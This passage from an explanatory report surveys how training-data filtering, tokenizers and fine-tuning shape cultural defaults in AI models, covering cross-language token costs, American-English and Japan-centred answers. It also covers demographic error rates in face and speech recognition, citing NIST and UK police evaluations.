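The improvement on ImageNet is also surprising, because 53% of its images come from the United States and Great Britain. Replacing English-only data with translated data from all languages raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.6 points in this study, but lowered it by 2.1 points in *No Filter*.

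The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that they had different amounts of English data. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million English image-caption pairs left after filtering, so their model trained on each one eight times. A new photo with a translated caption was probably more useful than another repetition. Pouget and colleagues drew on a far larger collection, where a translated pair was more likely to replace an English pair the model had not yet seen. Filtering alone does not explain the disagreement, because Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiment with a filter that removed about 60% of the data, and English-only training still scored higher on ImageNet. Neither study varied the size of the pool to test directly whether the supply of English data explains the difference.

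More diverse training data can improve results on most tests when the dataset is small (28 of 38 in one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues), but may lower scores on Western tests by a few points when the dataset is very large. Both studies found that it improved results on photos from around the world. For a company that sells photo search in Jakarta, that improvement matters more than losing two points on ImageNet.

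### Locating a photo and recognizing what is in it

Another way to include more of the world is to collect much more data and hardly filter it. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gathered 100 billion image-caption pairs and removed only harmful images and personal information. They then compared models trained on the full collection with models trained on a random tenth of it. All the models processed 100 billion examples, so those with the smaller collection went through it ten times. This kept the amount of computing the same, so the models differed only in the variety of their training data.

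One of the tests was to guess which country a Dollar Street photo came from. The researchers took the list of numbers that the model produced for each photo, trained a simple classifier on ten example photos per country, and had it guess the country of new ones. The table gives the accuracy of two sizes of model:

| Test | Medium model, 10 billion pairs | Medium model, 100 billion | Large model, 10 billion | Large model, 100 billion |
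|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating Dollar Street photos | 35.9% | 41.7% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Recognizing Dollar Street objects | 51.9% | 51.0% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| Recognizing GeoDE objects | 94.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.3% | 71.5% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Average of 15 Western tests | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

The extra data made both models clearly better at locating photos, while the Western average barely changed. Wang and colleagues count this as a gain in cultural diversity. But object recognition also hardly improved, and on Dollar Street the medium model got slightly worse. A model may use the tiles and electrical sockets to tell that a kitchen is in India, yet be unable to name the pressure cooker on the stove. Someone who photographs an appliance to find a spare part already knows the country and needs the appliance's name.

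More data did not close the income gap either. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes went from 29.8 to 30.4 points for the medium model and from 33.0 to 32.1 for the large one. This is not surprising, since a random sample ten times as large contains the same proportions of rich and poor homes.

The same study tested the effect of a CLIP filter. The researchers trained one model on 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP, and another on 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. The filter raised the average on the Western tests from 76.8% to 77.9%. On Dollar Street it lowered recognition from 50.6% to 48.6%, and accuracy at locating photos from 27.5% to 17.2%. Both datasets were in English and the same size, so neither language nor quantity explains the loss.

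They also tried a different filter, a model they had trained on raw web data to judge whether a caption matches its image. Accuracy at locating photos fell further, to 12.2%, but recognition of Dollar Street objects rose to 52.9%. Changing the filter can therefore improve one ability while worsening the other, so a developer who wants a product to recognize household objects has to test object recognition separately.

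### Showing rare languages more often

Even a nearly unfiltered collection contains very little text in some widely spoken languages. English accounted for 35.4% of the 100 billion pairs, while Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together accounted for 0.8%. Wang and colleagues raised each of these seven languages to 1% of the training examples by repeating existing pairs, a method called upsampling. Swahili pairs then appeared about 22 times as often as before.

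They then tested how often a model could pick out the right caption for a photo in each language. These are results for the medium model trained on the full collection:

| Language | Original share of data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.046% | 20.5% | 34.2% |
| Filipino | 0.111% | 28.6% | 39.8% |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 30.3% | 33.7% |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 36.3% | 38.5% |
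| Hebrew | 0.240% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| English | 35.353% | 48.3% | 49.1% |

(The languages are hard to compare with one another, because some captions in this test are more detailed than others. Pouget and colleagues found that the English ones tend to be less detailed.)

Upsampling raised scores for Swahili and Filipino by more than 10 points but did not improve them for Hindi. English scores did not fall, and ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Upsampling also costs less than collecting new data. However, a model that finds the right Swahili caption about a third of the time is still a poor basis for a search product.

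Upsampling did not improve object recognition, which went from 51.0% to 50.8% on Dollar Street and from 95.1% to 94.6% on GeoDE. It trains the model more on the words but adds no new photos. A developer whose product fails on stoves in Kenyan homes would probably do better to pay for new photographs, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for GeoDE.

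## How tokenizers and fine-tuning set cultural defaults

After filtering, tokenization and fine-tuning can also favor some users over others. A tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens. Companies charge by the token, so the choice of tokenizer affects how much each language costs to use. Fine-tuning can affect which country a model's answers default to when the user doesn't name one.

### How a tokenizer gets its pieces

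Most developers build tokenizers with a method called byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single characters or the bytes that encode them. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces in a sample of text and merges them into a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample contains "color" eight times and "colour" twice. The pairs c-o, o-l and l-o each occur ten times, so the first three merges build "colo". The most common pair is now "colo" and "r", which occurs eight times, so the fourth merge produces "color". If the vocabulary is full at that point, "color" is one token and "colour" is three: "colo", "u" and "r".

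Real vocabularies have room for both spellings, but not for every word in every language. The shortage is worst for scripts that are rare in the sample. An English letter takes one byte, while a letter in the Hindi or Odia script takes three, so text in these languages starts as more pieces and needs more merges.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) trained tokenizers on samples that differed only in their share of French. A French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English version when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when it contained 25%. Raising the share to 75% cut the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A modest share of French was therefore enough for most of the gain, although a language with its own alphabet might need more.

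### What the same sentence costs

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations into the languages of India. One of the tokenizers tested, o200k_base, which OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and GPT-5, split the average English sentence into 26.09 tokens.

The ratio of a language's token count to the English count determines both price and capacity:

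cost = English cost × ratio

usable context = context window ÷ ratio

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens. The table is based on a window of 128,000 tokens. The monthly bill is for an imaginary customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats on GPT-4o at November 2026 prices. Each chat would take 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English.

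| Language | Ratio | Tokens per sentence | Usable context, in English tokens | Monthly bill, in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 26 | 128,000 | 56,640 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 41 | 81,500 | 89,145 |
| Marathi | 1.82 | 47 | 70,300 | 102,829 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 131 | 25,500 | 283,601 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 358 | 9,300 | about 777,000 |

(The context column and the Santali bill apply the measured ratios to the English figures.)

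An Odia speaker pays five times as much as an English speaker for the same conversation, and a contract that fits easily in a model's context window in English may not fit in Odia. The price ratio would be somewhat smaller if each chat also included fixed instructions in English, which cost the same for everyone.

Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and 12.48 times as many for Odia. But the ratio for Santali, which several million people speak, rose from 12.76 to 13.72.

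A language can need many more tokens than English even if it uses the Latin alphabet. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compared programming lessons in six languages. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English, while Bengali, which doesn't, needed 1.56 times as many. Yoruba's tone marks and dotted letters are probably rare in the tokenizer's sample. The Yoruba lessons were machine translations, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found a higher ratio, 3.14, for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

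For a buyer, the choice of model can matter more than the language. Sarvam 105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, needs only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English and charges less per token. The Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees a month on it, although Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers. (Their company, like Serval's and Câmara's, is developing its own tokenizer or language model.)

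Prices per token can also mislead, because tokenizers split even English text differently. Serval found that the tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 5 models turned a set of English news articles into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers produced 52,000 to 54,000. A company comparing suppliers should therefore compare what each charges to process the same document in its customers' language.

A high token count makes a language more expensive to process, but it does not explain why a model would give an American answer. Serval cites research on 16 African languages in which models were less accurate where the tokenizer split words into more pieces. Those languages also tend to have little training text, which could explain both the extra splitting and the lower accuracy.

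### American English in the training data

Comparing two varieties of English makes it easier to trace a default from the training data to a model's answers. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour" or "elevator" and "lift". They looked for these forms in training data, tokenizers and models.

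In six collections of pretraining text, American spellings accounted for an average of 73% to 87% of uses of words that are spelled differently in American and British English. Where the two use different words, such as "flashlight" and "torch", the American word accounted for an average of 61% to 75% of uses.

Word lists miss differences in grammar and phrasing, so the researchers also scored whole documents. Their method takes every phrase of two to five words and looks up how often it appears in American and in British books. After dropping names and phrases made up only of very common words, it calculates how strongly each remaining phrase points to one variety:

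evidence = |log₂(A / B)| × |A − B| / (A + B)

A and B are the phrase's frequencies in American and British books. A phrase that is equally common in both counts for nothing. Suppose a document contains "at the weekend", which is eight times as common in British books, and "right now", which is twice as common in American ones. The first adds 3 × 7/9 = 2.33 to the British side, and the second adds 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 to the American side. The American share of the evidence is 0.33 / 2.67, or about 12%, so the document counts as British. (Phrases that contain a word from the list of pairs get 1.5 times the weight.)

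On 1,500 short news passages, the score told the American site HuffPost from the BBC 93% of the time, though some of that success may reflect the two outlets' topics and house styles. In samples of 10,000 documents from each pretraining collection, the score classified 72% to 80% as American.

Post-training data has a similar skew. In 21 public datasets, 76.17% of the 28.9 million uses of the listed forms were American. The share was highest, at 86.86%, in safety-preference data, in which raters mark the safer of two answers. That category contains only one dataset, from researchers at Peking University, so it is weak evidence about safety data in general.

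New models may be picking up American English from text that existing models generated. Employees of the American company Databricks wrote the dataset with the lowest share of American English (65.29%), while a language model generated most of the dataset with the highest (89.72%). But the pattern is not consistent, since volunteers wrote another dataset with a share of 83.08%.

### From the tokenizer to the answer

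British forms usually take more tokens than American ones. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs an average of 2.77 tokens for the British spellings and 2.65 for the American ones, a difference of about 4.5%. Where British and American English use different words, the difference is 16%. Some British spellings, such as "programme", are simply longer. Few words in an ordinary text differ between the two, so a British customer's bill would hardly change.

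A company's home country does not determine how its tokenizer works. StableLM 2, from a British company, splits every listed word exactly as GPT-4 does because its developers reused an American vocabulary.

Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether models assign higher probabilities to American forms. They gave ten models pairs of sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", using only pairs with equal token counts so that the tokenizer could not explain the result. All ten models gave the American version a higher probability.

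Five of the ten were base models, and the other five were their post-trained versions. The gap was larger after post-training for all five pairs. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.189 to 0.264 per token on a logarithmic scale. In a six-token sentence, the American version would be about three times as probable as the British one before post-training and about five times as probable afterwards. Post-training can make a model's predictions more confident in general, which would widen the gap even if the training examples contained no extra American spelling.

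In the last test, ten models answered 600 questions in about 50 words each. The instructions asked for either "English" or "British English". These are the shares of answers that the score classified as American for four of the models:

| Model | Encyclopedic questions, "English" | Encyclopedic questions, "British English" | Informal questions, "English" | Informal questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
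| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |

With the plain "English" instruction, 66% to 79% of answers counted as American across all ten models, close to the 72% to 80% of pretraining documents that did. The models appear to reproduce the mix in their data without clearly exaggerating it.

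### Is an equal split a fair baseline?

Whether these shares are biased depends on the reference population, and 50% is a convenient midpoint that isn't inherently fair. About 340 million people live in the United States and 69 million in the United Kingdom. If the reference population included only those two countries, a fair American share would be about 83%, and most of the collections would contain too little American English.

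However, most of the world's roughly 1.53 billion English speakers, including those who speak it as a second language, live outside the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that British conventions became established in schools, courts and newspapers in countries including India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand. In proportion to speakers, American English's fair share would be only 22% if everyone outside the United States used British conventions, and 61% if half did.

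The true share is probably between those last two figures, since some countries teach American English and others mix the two varieties. American English is therefore probably over-represented relative to its number of speakers, but by less than a comparison with 22% suggests. A spelling checker for Indian schools should use Indian conventions regardless of the worldwide share.

When the instruction asks for "British English", the user has already said what they want, so the answers can be judged without counting speakers. The small models largely failed this test, and the larger ones often did too. But the scoring classifies every answer as either American or British, and a 50-word paragraph may contain nothing distinctive of either. A British reader would probably find some of the 45% for GPT-4o normal.

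### Why so many answers are about Japan

If models favored whatever was most common in Western data, they should choose Western countries as examples. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tested this with 1,320 cultural questions in each of 24 languages, or 31,680 in total. The questions covered topics from food to politics and named no country. In a typical prompt, they asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to choose the place and answer briefly.

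Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered, and another model recorded which countries each answer named. In a hand check of 264 answers, those records were 98% accurate.

Models mostly chose a country where the prompt's language is official. This happened in 43% of answers from Cohere's Command R and 78% of those from GPT-4o mini. It was most common in languages with little text online. In Assamese, 83% of answers were about such a country, compared with 31% in English.

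Among all other countries, Japan led in five models, tied with the United States in one and trailed it in two:

| Model | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Qwen3-Next | 1,861 | 483 |
| Magistral Small | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 936 | 2,064 |
| GPT-4o mini | 811 | 944 |

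The counting rule exaggerates Japan's lead. Because English is spoken in the United States, the table excludes the 2,028 times the models named the United States in English but includes the 2,893 times they named Japan. In the 22 languages where both countries count as foreign, each led in 11. Japan's total across those languages was still about 18% higher, and the models also named it more often in English.

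The prompt also makes the model choose a country, which users rarely ask it to do. Someone told to pick any place and describe its traditional dances may pick one with famous traditions, without assuming that the person asking lives there. The models favored the United States over Japan for economics and geography. When Mor-Lan and colleagues asked about matters such as the drinking age without inviting a choice, answers that belonged to the wrong country were commonly American. The Japanese result therefore shows which country models use as an example, which may differ from the one they assume a user is in.

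### Before and after fine-tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also asked the English questions to eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions. These are the average numbers of mentions per model:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| Mexico | 34 | 14 |
| No usable answer | 243 | 13 |

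The researchers conclude that tuning pushes models toward both Japan and the United States, but their evidence is much stronger for Japan. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, while mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four. The base models also left many more questions unanswered. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

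To narrow down the stage, the researchers used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions. One is from just after supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that trains the model on sample answers.

| Model | Country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| Olmo 3 7B | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |
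| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |

The first clear signs of concentration appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and later training did not remove them. Even models from the same developer favored different countries. Olmo 3 7B named Japan most often, while OLMo 2 7B named the United States most often.

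One weakness of the comparison is that the base models needed a different prompt, which included sample questions with answers. Two of those answers named a country, and the researchers discarded any reply that copied either one. As a check, they gave the same prompt to three of the tuned OLMo models, which still named Japan and the United States often. The change of prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

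### Where the bias enters

The two studies suggest that models acquire different defaults at different stages of training. The preference for American spelling already exists in the pretraining data and in base models, and post-training seems to strengthen it. The preference for Japan as an example is weak in base models and appears mostly after supervised fine-tuning.

Findings also differ depending on what researchers measure. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models, including OLMo 2. They compared the probabilities of sentences such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes emerged within the first 7% of pretraining, and post-training barely changed it. The preference was stronger for words that often appeared together in the training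 text. By contrast, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes the values a model expresses, and that later preference training rarely changes them.

One possible explanation for these findings is that pretraining teaches a model associations and spellings, while supervised fine-tuning teaches it which answer to give when a question has many possible answers. A model could then learn about family life in dozens of countries during pretraining and still default to Japan. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not check the sample answers for mentions of Japan, or retrain a model on the same answers with the countries changed, so it is unknown what in those answers would cause this.

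Until someone runs that experiment, a developer can ask the model the same open-ended questions after each stage of training and see when the answers narrow. If they narrow during fine-tuning, adding Kenyan web pages to the pretraining data may teach the model more about Kenya without making it mention Kenya more often.

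## Faces and voices: error rates by group

Bias is easier to measure in face and speech recognition than in a chatbot's choice of example countries. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so testers can count the errors for each group. A face system can make two kinds of error, which harm different people.

### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photos as showing the same person. A false match occurs when the score for photos of two different people reaches the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when the score for two photos of the same person falls below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

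Some systems compare one photo with another, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Others search a whole database for a match.

| Use | Effect of a false non-match | Effect of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | The owner has to try again | A stranger can open the phone |
| Searching past visa applicants at a border agency | Someone who was refused before can apply under a new name | Officials suspect an honest applicant of fraud |
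| Searching police photos for a suspect | The suspect stays unidentified | Police may investigate the wrong person |
| Checking shoppers against a watchlist | A banned person gets in | Staff confront an innocent customer |

A high false match rate for one group therefore makes phones less secure for its members and shops more likely to accuse them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted and sometimes banned customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

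### Gender Shades and the 2019 tests

Much of the early debate about bias cited *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies faces as male or female. The software performed poorly on darker-skinned women. *Gender Shades* did not test whether software can tell if two photos show the same person, which is a different task.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). The photos came from American police, visa, immigration and border records.

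False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On photos from immigration applications, false matches were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. On American police photos, they were most common for American Indians, and were also elevated for Black and Asian Americans.

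The immigration photos show how the algorithms handle populations from other parts of the world, while the police photos show how they handle minorities within a Western country. Error rates for the two may differ, since a developer could have many photos of Black Americans and few of Kenyans. NIST chose countries with little long-distance immigration so that country of birth would be a reasonable guide to ethnicity. Its European examples are countries such as Poland and Ukraine, so the immigration results don't compare the West with everyone else.

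Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false matches for women as for men. This pattern appeared across countries, so the geographic origin of the training data is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Algorithms developed in China

If missing training data causes the gap for East Asian faces, algorithms developed in East Asia should show less of it. Grother and colleagues found that "a number of" algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* also notes that algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference.

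Phillips, Jiang and colleagues found earlier evidence of the same pattern in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict settings that most security systems need, the Western combination recognized white faces more accurately than East Asian ones. The researchers compare this to the way people recognize faces of their own race more accurately.

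These results are good evidence against the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. In the NIST test, all the algorithms processed the same photos, so the cameras cannot explain the reversal. Training data is the most likely explanation, but NIST did not see that data or try to establish causes. It treated a developer's location as a rough guide to whose faces were in its training data. Chinese developers may also have tested and adjusted their software on East Asian faces, which could produce the same result. The finding also does not show whether their algorithms do better on African faces.

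### What the current tests show

Leading face recognition algorithms are now very accurate overall, but most still make more errors for some groups, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). False matches remain more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives results for one algorithm, made by Innovatrics, on men aged 20 to 35. Each man was compared with other men from the same country, with the same threshold for everyone.

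| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for Ghanaian men was about 15 times the rate for Polish men. NIST puts the same algorithm's rate for Nigerian women over 65 at about 1 in 72.

A rate of 1 in 1,550 may sound harmless, but a search compares one face with everyone in the database. False matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so for many algorithms a rough estimate is:

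false alarm rate = false match rate × number of people in the database from the same group

The false alarm rate is the share of searches that return a wrong person when the right one isn't in the database. NIST gives the example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. A search for a woman then has about a 20% chance of a false alarm, and a search for a man has a 0.8% chance. Women have far more false alarms even though they are the minority in the database. (The formula slightly overstates high rates. The exact figure for women is 18%.)

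The mix of people in a database can also exaggerate an algorithm's bias. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people from four regions for matches to 858,098 photos. For one algorithm, the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so each search for an East Asian woman had more chances to produce a false alarm. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 59 (200 × 27,994 / 94,115), which is still very large.

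Other algorithms did much better. With one, no group's false alarm rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST says some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019, so buyers need results for the specific algorithm they are considering.

### The UK police face search

British police can compare a photo of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photos. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to an official *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

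For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's facial recognition software by photographing 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searching for them among about 180,000 police photos. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and with no minimum match score the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them.

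With no threshold, however, every search returns someone, even if the right person isn't there. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and compared several thresholds:

| Group | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | False alarms, threshold 0.8 | False alarms, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
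| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false alarm rate for Black people was 5.5%, but nearly all of those false alarms involved women. At 0.9 there were no false alarms for any group, but the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. A stricter threshold can therefore replace a gap in false alarms with a gap in misses. The exact percentages are uncertain because the volunteers included only 60 Black women and 51 Black men.

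These results are for minorities within a Western country and would not transfer directly to a police force in Lagos. If nearly everyone in a database of the same size were Black, each search for a Black woman would have about three times as many chances of a false match. The "Asian" group includes British people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, while many of NIST's Asian results concern East Asians.

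### Who gets searched, and who gets listed

The person harmed by a false alarm in a police face search is usually someone already in the database, who may become a suspect. Most people wrongly listed as possible matches belong to the same demographic group as the person in the photo, so who police search for affects who appears on the lists.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated what would happen if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the wrong people ranked first, at a threshold of 0.7:

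| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of wrong candidates was about nine times their share of arrests. But if police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory concludes that whom police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

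The real numbers will differ, because the national database is about 100 times larger than the test database and is unlikely to have equal numbers from each group. The volunteers' photos were also generally clear, unlike many images from security cameras.

At the police setting, searches find the right person more than 99% of the time when that person is in the database, according to the official *Summary*. In the laboratory's test, hit rates that high required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where false alarms begin to appear. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces got a measure against the bias overturned after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects.

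Trained operators and investigating officers must check every candidate and must not act on a match alone. These checks should catch many errors, but Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces.

Police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says later versions have significantly reduced the bias.

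The government has since bought a different algorithm, from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm made no errors for any group on the same photos when the threshold was within a certain range. Above that range, gaps between groups returned. At a threshold where the algorithm found 95% of people overall, it found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people. With 19 million photos and blurry search images, the error-free range may be narrower than it was with 180,000 clear police photos, or may not exist.

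Police also use face recognition live, to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) says that neither of two tests of its system found that it disproportionately misidentifies people, but this is the force's own reading of the results. Live systems can use shorter lists, and comparing a face with a watchlist of 1,800 people creates a hundredth as many chances of a false match as comparing it with a database of 180,000.

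### Cameras, lighting and thresholds

A gap between groups can have causes other than missing training photos. False matches occur even with excellent photos, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause. False non-matches depend much more on the photo being matched. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and strong lighting can overexpose fair skin. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle.

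In the 2019 tests, differences between groups varied with photo quality. On American police photos, taken with equipment designed to work for all skin tones, Black people had the lowest false non-match rate of any group. On lower-quality photos from border crossings, the rate was generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The two sets of photos show different people, so the comparison isn't exact, but Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality. A border agency with this problem should probably improve its lighting before paying for a new algorithm.

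The time between two photos also affects error rates, because faces age. Asian people and American Indians had higher false non-match rates on the police photos, and the researchers note that this could be because the photos of people in these groups were taken further apart.

A threshold can also cause a gap if developers set it using one population and customers use it on another. In the Innovatrics example, a threshold that produces one false match in 24,000 among young Polish men would produce one in 1,550 if the product were sold unchanged in Ghana. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate. This requires no new training data, but a stricter threshold also causes more misses, as the British test shows.

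### Counting misheard words

Speech recognition turns audio into text, and its standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

Suppose a customer in Lagos asks for a ride to Ikeja, a district of the city, by saying, "Please book a taxi to Ikeja at nine." The software transcribes this as "Please book taxi to a cage at nine." It has dropped "a" before "taxi", replaced "Ikeja" with "cage" and added "a" before "cage". That makes three errors in eight spoken words, a word error rate of 37.5%.

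The measure gives every word equal weight. Dropping the first "a" does no harm, but the driver needs "Ikeja" to know where to go. If the software had written "Please book a taxi to Ikea at nine", the error rate would have been only 12.5%, but the taxi might have taken the customer to the wrong place. A low average can therefore hide repeated failures on local names.

Word error rates are also hard to compare across languages. Swahili often puts into one word what English says in several, so one misheard sound can raise the error rate more in Swahili than in English. Comparisons between speakers of the same language are more reliable.

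Koenecke and colleagues found higher speech recognition error rates for Black Americans than for white Americans in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). Tatman had earlier examined gender and dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions. In *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026), Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash cite both studies as evidence that speech systems work worse for some groups, often because of unbalanced training data.

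As with faces, recording conditions rather than training data can cause a gap between groups. A cheap microphone or a noisy street makes any speaker harder to understand. If people in one group are more likely to call from a busy market, their error rate will be higher even if the training data includes plenty of their speech. Testers can separate the two causes by having people from each group read the same sentences into the same device in the same room, so that any remaining gap isn't due to recording conditions.

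### Thousands of hours from a few voices

Black Americans speak a variety of English, a language with a great deal of recorded speech. Pashto, which more than 60 million people speak, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, had almost no freely available recordings until recently. In June 2023, the Pashto section of Common Voice, a collection of speech recorded by volunteers, contained 1.49 hours. By December 2025 it had 2,768.7 hours, compared with 157 in the Arabic section.

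The total overstates how much of the data is ready to use. Volunteers also check one another's recordings, and only 975.89 hours had passed this check. Most of the rest was still waiting to be checked.

Jahani and colleagues found that a small share of the 6,654 contributors made most of the checked recordings. The Gini coefficient, the inequality measure used earlier for countries' shares of datasets, was 0.941, about what it would be if 390 people had each recorded the same amount and the other 6,260 nothing. A system trained on this data could perform very well on those few voices and still perform poorly on other speakers.

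The volunteers are also mostly young. People in their twenties and thirties made about 79% of the recordings, and people aged sixty or over made less than 0.1%. In a test set with the same mix, errors on older speakers would barely affect the average error rate.

The balance between men and women is unclear. About 58% of recordings are labeled female and 0.26% male, and nearly all the rest are unlabeled, so men's share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 42%. The researchers listened to 300 unlabeled recordings and thought many of the voices sounded male, so counting only labeled recordings would probably understate men's share. The percentages also count recordings rather than people, so a few very active volunteers could change them a lot.

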